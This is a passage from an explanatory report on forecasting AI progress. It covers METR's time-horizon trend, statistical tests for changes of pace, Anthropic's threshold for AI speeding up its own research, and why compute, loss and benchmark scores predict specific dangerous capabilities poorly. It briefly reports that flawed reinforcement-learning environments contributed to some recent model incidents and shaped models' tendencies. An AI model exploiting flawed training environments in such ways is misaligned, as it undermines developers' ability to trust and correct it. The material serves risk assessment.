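where α is higher for better models and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human time therefore makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. This assumption can have odd effects. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its performance was now better. Success on the short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner.

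Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a spline, a smooth curve whose steepness can vary but which never slopes downwards. Their second version also used item-response theory, the statistical approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on its family of similar tasks. They tested both versions by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Both predicted better than a strong version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy, though for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

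The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a rise in time horizon from 4 to 15 minutes, almost two doublings on METR's chart, may represent only a small gain in ability. Most of the affected models date from the GPT-4 era. For some of them, the new time horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, however. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its time horizon and rescaled the results, the points matched METR's almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's line may therefore be a good measure of ability on these tasks even where the conversion into hours is wrong.

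They also found that repeated attempts contain less information than their number suggests. If attempts were independent, a model should have passed or failed every attempt at a task in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. The formula for groups of related models applies here too. Six attempts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 would be worth only 1.7 independent ones.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 re-analysis of human times allowed for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks whose times METR had to estimate because nobody had succeeded. This widened the intervals for time horizons by 14% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

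The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for example because stronger professionals had taken METR's harder tasks. If this made the longest tasks look half as long as they should relative to the shortest, the measured rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours, which is 7.5 doublings, would correspond to a true rise of 8.5, and the true doubling time would be about 12% shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

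Both re-analyses use METR's own tasks and test results. Their agreement shows that the doubling time does not depend much on the statistical method, but METR's estimate and the two re-analyses are not three separate measurements of AI progress. Agreement between different indices can also be weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked to improve AI in these areas, where computers can easily check the answers.

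Tests in other fields would provide more independent evidence, but the method does not always work there. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which how long a task took humans was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed at it.

### Where the comparison with stock returns fails

Overlap, shared data and common trends all affect AI indicators, but forecasting AI capability differs from forecasting stock returns. A stock return is a change in value, and most of it is unpredictable. If shares return an average of 6 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 18 points, it takes 36 years of data for that average to be two standard errors above zero. AI capability is a level that accumulates because developers keep what they learned from the last model, so it has a strong upward trend that a few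 years of data can reveal.

For models since 2023 in METR's data, time horizons double every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 3.4. The slope is nearly ten standard errors above zero. The standard error would have to be about five times larger before anyone could reasonably doubt that time horizons on these tasks are rising. The poor record of stock-return predictors is therefore no reason to dismiss the AI trend itself.

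That record is more relevant to forecasts of changes in the trend. Economists wanted to know whether a high dividend yield predicted higher returns than usual. AI forecasters would similarly ask whether today's compute or loss predicts faster or slower progress than usual next year. They have less evidence for answering this than economists, who had more than a century of returns and still disagreed.

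Traders can erode a pattern in returns by trading on it, but nobody makes money by cancelling out an improvement in AI. Investors who believe in the AI trend may instead help it continue by paying for more chips. However, developers can train their models for the skills that a popular benchmark measures. Scores may then rise faster than ability on other work, making the indicator less informative even though its trend looks as strong as ever.

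The Stambaugh bias does not apply directly either, because compute and benchmark scores have no common component like the share price. But a similar error can appear when forecasters use an index to predict its own growth. If one model's score is too high by chance, the next increase will look too small, so progress will seem to slow after every unusually good result.

### Slope, interval and date

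Dependence affects the slope less than the confidence interval around it, because errors that all models share largely cancel in the slope. METR calculates its interval for the doubling time by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, but not the models themselves. The interval therefore doesn't reflect how easily developers could have released a somewhat different series of models, with a different slope.

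Nobody knows how much wider the interval should be, but the effect on a forecast date could be large enough to matter. For example, going from a time horizon of 12 hours to one of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or about 16 months at METR's estimated pace. METR's interval gives a range of 13 to 20 months. Doubling the uncertainty in the slope would widen that range to about 12 to 28 months, with most of the extra width on the late side.

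Closely related data points are also little help in choosing between curves. The blog post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted three kinds of trend to METR's results in February 2026 and calculated when each would reach time horizons of one month and 125 years. The linear trend has a constant doubling time, while the other two bend upwards.

| Trend | One month, average forecast | One month, 95% range | 125 years, average forecast | 125 years, 95% range |
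|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

The average forecast dates for the one-month threshold differ by up to ten months. For the 125-year threshold, the linear and quadratic forecasts are two and a half years apart, and each lies outside the other's 95% range. Each range assumes that its own curve is correct, so a forecaster who reports only one leaves out much of the uncertainty about the date.

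## How soon can a change of pace be recognised?

Extending a trend gives the right date only if the pace holds, so forecasters want to notice quickly when it changes. But nearly all the evidence for a trend break, a lasting change in a trend's slope or level, comes from data collected after the break, so there is hardly any at first.

### Fitting a line that bends

The usual test fits a line that can bend once:

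x(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) + e(t)

Here τ is the date of the bend and e(t) is the distance between a reading and the line. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. The slope ratio, (b + c)/b, is the new pace as a multiple of the old one.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust, c and τ. To judge whether the better fit justifies them, researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

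BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of readings, k is the number of fitted coefficients, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances from the line. The curve with the lower BIC wins. With 13 readings, the two extra coefficients add 2 × ln 13, or 5.1, so the bent line wins only if it cuts RSS by about a third. With 50 readings, a cut of about a seventh is enough.

Choosing the date of the bend after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely. In a standard case that the economist Donald Andrews worked out in 1993, a test statistic has to exceed 3.8 if the researcher fixed the date in advance, but nearly 9 if they picked the most favourable date. Testing again after every new model has a similar effect. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that someone who tests accumulating data five times at the 5% level has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

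A rough calculation shows how long a real change can stay hidden. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, a developer releases eight models a year, and their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the forecaster knows the old trend and the date of the break, the standard error of the new slope after L years is roughly

σ√3 / (√r × L^1.5)

where σ is the scatter and r is the number of models a year. The error shrinks faster than time passes because waiting brings more models and also spreads them over a longer period. If the level may have jumped at the break as well, the forecaster has to estimate the jump too, and the standard error doubles. The table shows how long the change in slope takes to reach two standard errors.

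| New pace, relative to the old | Months, if there was no jump | Months, if there may have been a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 10 | 17 |
| 1.9 times | 5 | 8 |
| 3 times | 3 | 5 |

Even after these waits, an ordinary test would miss the change about half the time. Real waits are probably longer, because nobody knows the date of the break beforehand and related models provide less information than independent ones. Some scores are also much noisier than in this example. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's early model LLaMA-13B has an ECI score of about 100, with an interval from 90 to 106.

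A new method also takes time to reach a finished model. dprkay guesses that the delay is three to six months for improvements in pretraining, so capability growth may speed up months after research does.

### Epoch AI's eight curves

A bent line is only one way to describe faster progress. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

| Curve | What it implies about the pace |
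|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two straight lines, for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group, with separate levels |
| A line with at most one bend, chosen by BIC | Changes once, if at all |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises steadily, at a rate the data determine |
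| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

For time horizons, Epoch AI fitted these curves to the logarithm of the horizon. On that scale, a straight line means exponential growth, and an exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The study covered four indicators. The first forecasts for each one used only data up to the month shown.

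| Indicator | Initial data end in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Strong evidence of faster progress |
| METR's time horizon | January 2024 | Strong evidence of faster progress |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Strong evidence of faster progress |
| An index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark | January 2025 | No sign of faster progress |

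WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why a single straight line fitted its results best. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis might have missed a change of pace.

The researchers checked the rankings by dropping one reading at a time to see whether a different curve ranked first. They also prepared the data in four ways, including one that counted only record-setting models and one that used the main numbered releases from three developers. The broad conclusions held each time. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for faster progress on the first three indicators but weak for any particular curve.

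On those three indicators, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and also improved faster. A jump brings near and distant thresholds forward by the same amount of time, while a faster pace brings distant ones forward by more. Suppose a threshold is 30 points away and the index rises by 15 points a year. A jump of 5 points brings the crossing forward by four months, and doubling the pace brings it forward by a year. For a threshold 90 points away, the jump still saves four months, but doubling the pace saves three years.

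Epoch AI also warns that the arrival of reasoning models involved several changes. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power while answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning, so the curves cannot be used to separate the effects of these changes.

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. Epoch AI's comparison appeared 19 months later. Forecasters had suspected a change sooner, but anyone who suspected one in early 2025 would have had only a few models as evidence.

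### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The bend in OpenAI's loss figures is much sharper. Cotra, Denain and their co-author Tom Cunningham placed it in February 2026, when the yearly fall in loss went from 0.022 to 0.156, a slope ratio of 7.1. Their fit excluded an unreleased internal model.

If a capability were expected after a further fall of 0.05, it would be 2.3 years away at the old slope and less than four months away at the new one. A forecaster using the old slope in January 2026 would have had no reason to treat it as urgent.

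The ratio is less certain than the new slope because calculating it means dividing by the old slope, which is very small. If the old slope were 0.012 or 0.032 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 13 or 4.9, even with the same new slope. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's range for the ratio as about 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend. If all of that range came from the new slope, a fall of 0.05 would take between three and seven months.

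How long the new pace will last depends on its cause. AI systems may have begun to speed up OpenAI's own research. If so, the pace should hold, and may increase as the systems improve. The timing fits this explanation, but better research and more training compute both lower the loss, so the loss curve alone is little help in telling them apart.

Another possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, which would have left time to increase scale further, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw does not claim to be certain, but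 calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the fast pace is temporary. METR's new slope implies a fall of about 0.117 in the nine months to November 2026. If those nine months also included two missed years of progress, the normal pace would be 0.117/2.75, or about 0.043 a year. At that pace, a further fall of 0.05 would take about 14 months once OpenAI had caught up. This is much slower than the new slope implies, but faster than the old slope does.

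A detail in OpenAI's data supports this explanation. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. So OpenAI could already reach that loss a year before the bend, but its next few models did not build on it.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could also be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits the same passage into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the passage equally well will have a loss per token about 11% higher. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress between the two models and make the early slope too flat. The change would not explain the steep fall after February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.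 OpenAI also admits that it has little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but does not rule it out.

METR thinks Anthropic's loss, whose curve Kaplan published on 4 December, also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not comparable. According to Techkoll, METR suggests that the difference is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. Catching up therefore probably explains part of OpenAI's large ratio, but it doesn't explain why progress also seems to have sped up at Anthropic, where loss had not stalled.

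### Why other indices show no break

If OpenAI's base models began improving several times faster in February 2026, one might expect a bend in benchmark indices too. Neither the ECI nor METR's own Capability Index (MCI) shows one at that time. In a note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that this is because models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes.

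For example, an index might rise by 15 points a year, with pretraining contributing 3 points in 2025 and 10 in 2026, and better use of output contributing the rest. Pretraining's contribution would more than triple, but the index would show no bend. This requires one source to slow down just as the other speeds up. Developers moving staff and compute between the two could cause this, but it could also be a coincidence. The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

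The explanation also fits the earlier break, in 2024. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability, measured by the ECI and other indicators, with almost no change in loss. Forecasters would have missed that break if they had tracked only OpenAI's loss, and the 2026 break if they had tracked only the ECI.

### A threshold defined by pace

Most capability thresholds describe what a model can do, but Anthropic has one that describes how fast its models are improving. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets this threshold, which it calls dramatic acceleration, when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather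 than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A forecaster can compare this threshold directly with a slope ratio, but in the first half of 2026 the ratio depended heavily on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above Anthropic's earlier models on AECI.

A single high score can look like a change of pace. Suppose six models appear at equal intervals over about seven months. The first five lie on an old trend of 15 points a year, and the sixth is 8 points above it. A straight line fitted to the six alone has a slope of about 26 points a year, a ratio of 1.8 to the old slope. If the line has to meet the old trend at the start of the period, the ratio is 1.35.

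More data does not quickly correct the second method. If six more models follow at the same intervals, each 8 points above the old trend, the pace has not changed since the jump. But the joined line now gives a ratio of 1.5, because it can't represent a jump and becomes steeper instead.

Mowshowitz accepts that the scores of public models alone were consistent with a jump at Mythos and no other change, but thinks the internal models' scores, which METR published in November, rule this out. Those scores raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit, and proposes a jump followed by a steeper slope. Under this alternative, the ratio rises from 1.63 to 1.69 if the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from using it.

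In May, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but found Anthropic's case inadequate. The case relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, and it recommended more leading indicators.

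In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

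METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after more than eleven weeks of work at the company. The table combines METR's figures, as given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), with dprkay's two alternatives.

| Estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
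| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump and ten-week delay | 1.69 |

Readers cannot check the overall judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models' scores are nearing the maximum.

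The public AECI figures can't show whether the ratio has reached two. Treating METR's interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and counting only sampling error, gives roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio was above two. If the true ratio is 1.9, the standard error would have to shrink by a factor of about 7.5 before the interval excluded two. Since the error is inversely proportional to the 1.5 power of time, that would take almost four years from October 2025, even if the pace stayed constant and the old slope were known exactly.

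The measured acceleration depends on the old slope as well as the new one. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. One of its explanations for the lower all-developer figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low (Bot Mutiny). If the true baseline slope were 20% faster, a new-to-old ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

Anthropic did not have to wait for the data, because its threshold also covers progress it expects. In a securities filing at the start of November, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed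 in current ones. Including expectations lets a company act sooner, but the date of crossing then depends partly on the company's own judgement.

### A late arrival of reasoning training?

Even if progress at Anthropic has doubled, AI may not be the reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that the company may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

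The highest ECI score achieved by any model began rising roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. When nostalgebraist separated the scores by developer, the speedup appeared at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. At both companies, progress was about linear before and after the break. Each company seems to have had only one doubling. If reasoning training had caused the 2024 break and AI-aided research had added another, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024.

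A combined trend can also speed up when none of its parts does. The blog post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. If OpenAI starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 1 and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

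METR's all-developer ratio of 1.4 is roughly what one would expect if other companies had sped up before October 2025. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of Anthropic's acceleration. dprkay points out that an Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured a "redacted non-AI factor" as the explanation.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both views could fit with a late start to reasoning training, if that start caused the initial change of pace and AI assistance has since sustained it. METR's reasons for these views are redacted.

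Cotra offers a way to check whether AI could be responsible. Progress comes from training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute is growing no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Improving methods takes both research work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement takes about nine times as much research work. Cotra adds that good ideas get harder to find, and settles on an uncertain estimate of about ten times.

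Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from internal models, which is surprisingly close. This is only weak confirmation, because METR warned in May that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

The cause of the speedup makes little difference to a forecast for the next few months, since both explanations start from the same current slope. It matters for later dates and for Anthropic's threshold, which can be met only if AI is a plausible cause. If reasoning training caused a single speedup, AECI should keep rising at about its present 29 points a year. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the slope should keep getting steeper. With the scatter and release rate assumed in the first table, a further 30% increase in the slope would take about 7 to 11 months to reach two standard errors.

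## Why does general progress not date a particular dangerous capability?

Even a forecaster who measured the trend perfectly and noticed every change of pace at once would know only how fast AI was improving in general. Most capability thresholds describe something particular, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Inferring a particular capability from general progress takes several steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, models with lower loss tend to score better on tests, and models with better scores can usually do more damage if misused.

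Each link in the chain adds error, so the relationship between compute and harm is weaker than any single link. If the errors at each link are independent, the correlations multiply. As an invented example, suppose compute has a correlation of 0.9 with loss (ignoring signs), loss has a correlation of 0.8 with test scores, and test scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the harm a model could do. Compute would then have a correlation of 0.43 with harm and explain about 19% of the variation in it. These correlations are between departures from the trend, since over time everything in the chain moves together.

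### From compute to loss

The first link is the strongest. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. With Hoffmann's estimates of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the gap between L and E.

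The formula holds only for a fixed training method and kind of data. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match performance that had taken 10²⁶ operations 27 months earlier.

Outsiders also misjudge how much compute developers use. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish and Jared Kaplan were the first two names on the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, so neither is naturally sceptical about the importance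 of compute.

The floor, E, is also a problem, because if we don't know how low loss can go, we can't tell how much of the possible improvement is left. OpenAI's Pachocki lists the floor among the weaknesses of loss as a measure, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

### From loss to general ability

Kaplan's December 2026 post compares OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's own capability scores for the same models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) both report the figures:

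| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. That gap is a year and a half of progress at about 15 points a year, roughly Anthropic's pace before its recent acceleration. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 better than o3's, an improvement that took OpenAI more than a year at its pace before the 2026 break, yet GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

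Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes for GPT-4o and o3. In this second stage of training, a model attempts a problem, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes the steps that led to good grades more likely. The model can learn this way to work through a problem at length, check intermediate results, use tools and try again after a mistake. It may already have had the knowledge it needed after pretraining but rarely used it well. None of these gains affect pretraining loss.

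Kaplan still thinks loss can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, and he regards it as something like a lower bound on ability. A model with a very low loss is unlikely to be weak, but later training may have made a model strong despite a mediocre loss.

A high loss also may not mean that the base model is weak. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so have a high loss. More common choices, such as the training mixture or the test format, can also change the loss, as oaoage reports from Kaplan's post.

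The evidence for loss as an indicator is stronger when researchers control these choices. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a 2025 study led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan found that loss tracked capability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. A developer comparing its own base models may be able to hold the data constant, but outsiders comparing finished models from several companies cannot.

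### From general ability to a particular task

Even among base models, a steady fall in loss does not guarantee steady progress on each task. In the regular case, a task score y follows a curve such as

y = a × exp(cx) + b

where x is the loss on a fixed body of text. Researchers estimate a, b and c from small models and use the curve to predict a larger one. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at how often this works. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted the results by shape. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped about, showed no trend or stayed low and then rose abruptly.

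The shape also depended on the set-up. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on code instead of web text, the apparent advantage of one training corpus over another sometimes reversed. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two collections of models. Scores on a common-sense reasoning test followed a clean curve in one collection but rose and fell in the other, probably because of details such as the number of answer choices.

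The 39% figure is not an estimate of the share of dangerous abilities that are predictable. Most of the models were small by current standards, and some tasks may have looked irregular only because the models were too weak or too similar. One reading-comprehension test showed no trend in the collection with a narrow range of losses but did show one in the collection with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues also say better methods might overcome some of the difficulties.

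The study that supplied the 46 tasks reached a more optimistic conclusion. Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error on 17 of the tasks quite accurately, using about a twentieth of the compute needed to train the larger model. The two results are compatible because an average is much easier to forecast than any one task. If each task deviates from its expected score by 8 points and the deviations are independent, the average of 17 tasks deviates by only about 2 points. An accurate forecast of the average can therefore still be wrong about the one task that someone is worried about.

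In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto made the best-known argument that individual abilities can be predicted. They collected benchmark scores for about 80 public models rather than training new ones. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in the scores, and the first alone accounted for about 80%. Within a model family, these factors rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, although some families gained much more ability from the same compute than others.

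Ruan and colleagues then related the factors to harder tasks through an S-shaped curve. They fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to predict how stronger ones would perform, including GPT-4 on tasks where a model acts as an agent. The predictions were fairly accurate, even for some abilities that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly.

Meta did something similar for its largest Llama 3 model in the same year. It predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers on a science test, then used results from earlier models to convert this into a test score. The forecast covered four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low.

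These successes show that a particular ability can be predicted well before a model has it. But every case had a test with known answers, and in most, weaker models already scored above chance. Developers can create these conditions for many skills, including some components of dangerous ones. Creating them is much harder for a whole operation that no model has completed and that nobody wants to carry out as a test.

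### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described dozens of "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at three-digit addition, while the larger ones did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came mainly from how answers were scored. Over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, one of which required the whole answer to match exactly. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the models improved smoothly.

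In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on several tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, well-chosen measures now reduce the irregularity in performance but don't eliminate it.

Schaeffer's explanation gives limited help in dating a threshold, because success in the real world is often all-or-nothing too. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attacker who gets through four of five defences has not got in. A smoother measure can give advance warning, but only if the forecaster knows how to convert its scores into the chance of complete success.

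### Tasks with many steps

If a task has n steps that each succeed with probability p, and a single failure makes the whole task fail, the chance of success is pⁿ. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 95% per step, its success rate is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%.

The next table assumes that the error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Success per step | Five-step task | 20-step task |
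|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 88% | 60% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 94% | 78% |

Someone who tested only the 20-step task would see almost no improvement for a year and then a rapid rise, even though the underlying progress was steady. They could have predicted the rise by tracking the individual steps, but only if they knew how many steps the task required. A model succeeds at an n-step task half the time when its error rate per step is about 0.69/n, or 3.4% for 20 steps. Doubling the number of steps halves the error rate required, so the model reaches 50% success a year later. A forecaster who cannot tell whether an operation has 20 critical steps or 80 is therefore unsure of the date by two years, even with perfect knowledge of the trend.

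Real tasks differ from this model in ways that mostly make the capability arrive earlier. An AI model may notice and correct a mistake. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, notices half of its mistakes and retries those steps once, its success rate rises from 90% to 94.5% per step and from 12% to 32% on the whole task. This may be part of how reinforcement learning raises scores on long tasks without any change in loss. An attacker may also be able to restart the whole task. Ten independent attempts with a 12% chance each give a 73% chance of at least one success, so a model can be dangerous long before it is reliable if failed attempts go unnoticed and do little to set the attacker back.

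Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 19 steps right 99% of the time but the last one only 10% of the time, so it completes the task about 8% of the time. General progress that raises the 19 easier steps to 99.9% increases this only to just under 10%. If a developer then improves the difficult step to 90%, perhaps while working on something harmless that uses the same skill, the success rate rises to 88%. A broad capability index would barely change. To forecast the date, a forecaster would need to know which step was limiting the model and when it would improve, and an average over many benchmarks reveals almost nothing about either.

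### From test scores to harm

The last link is the weakest because it depends on much more than the model. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. That depends on the novice's patience and skill, the available materials and equipment, and whether the model's safeguards block the request. Two models with the same score on a written test could differ greatly in how much they help a novice. Pachocki acknowledges that loss is detached from evaluations people can act on, and the same is partly true of benchmark indices.

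The direct way to measure how much a model helps is an experiment that gives some people access to the model and others only ordinary resources, then compares how many complete the task. If 5% would succeed without the model and 15% with it, each group needs about 140 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time the results are in, the developer may have released a better model. Evaluators therefore have only a few data points linking scores to harm, and often none near the threshold. Biology has studies of this kind, and cybersecurity has records of real attacks, but no one has a fitted curve comparable to the ones for loss.

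Harm depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic says that it uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Such training could leave two models with identical index scores but quite different tendencies.

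### What legal compute thresholds can do

Legislators nevertheless chose compute, the indicator at the far end of this chain, to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI.

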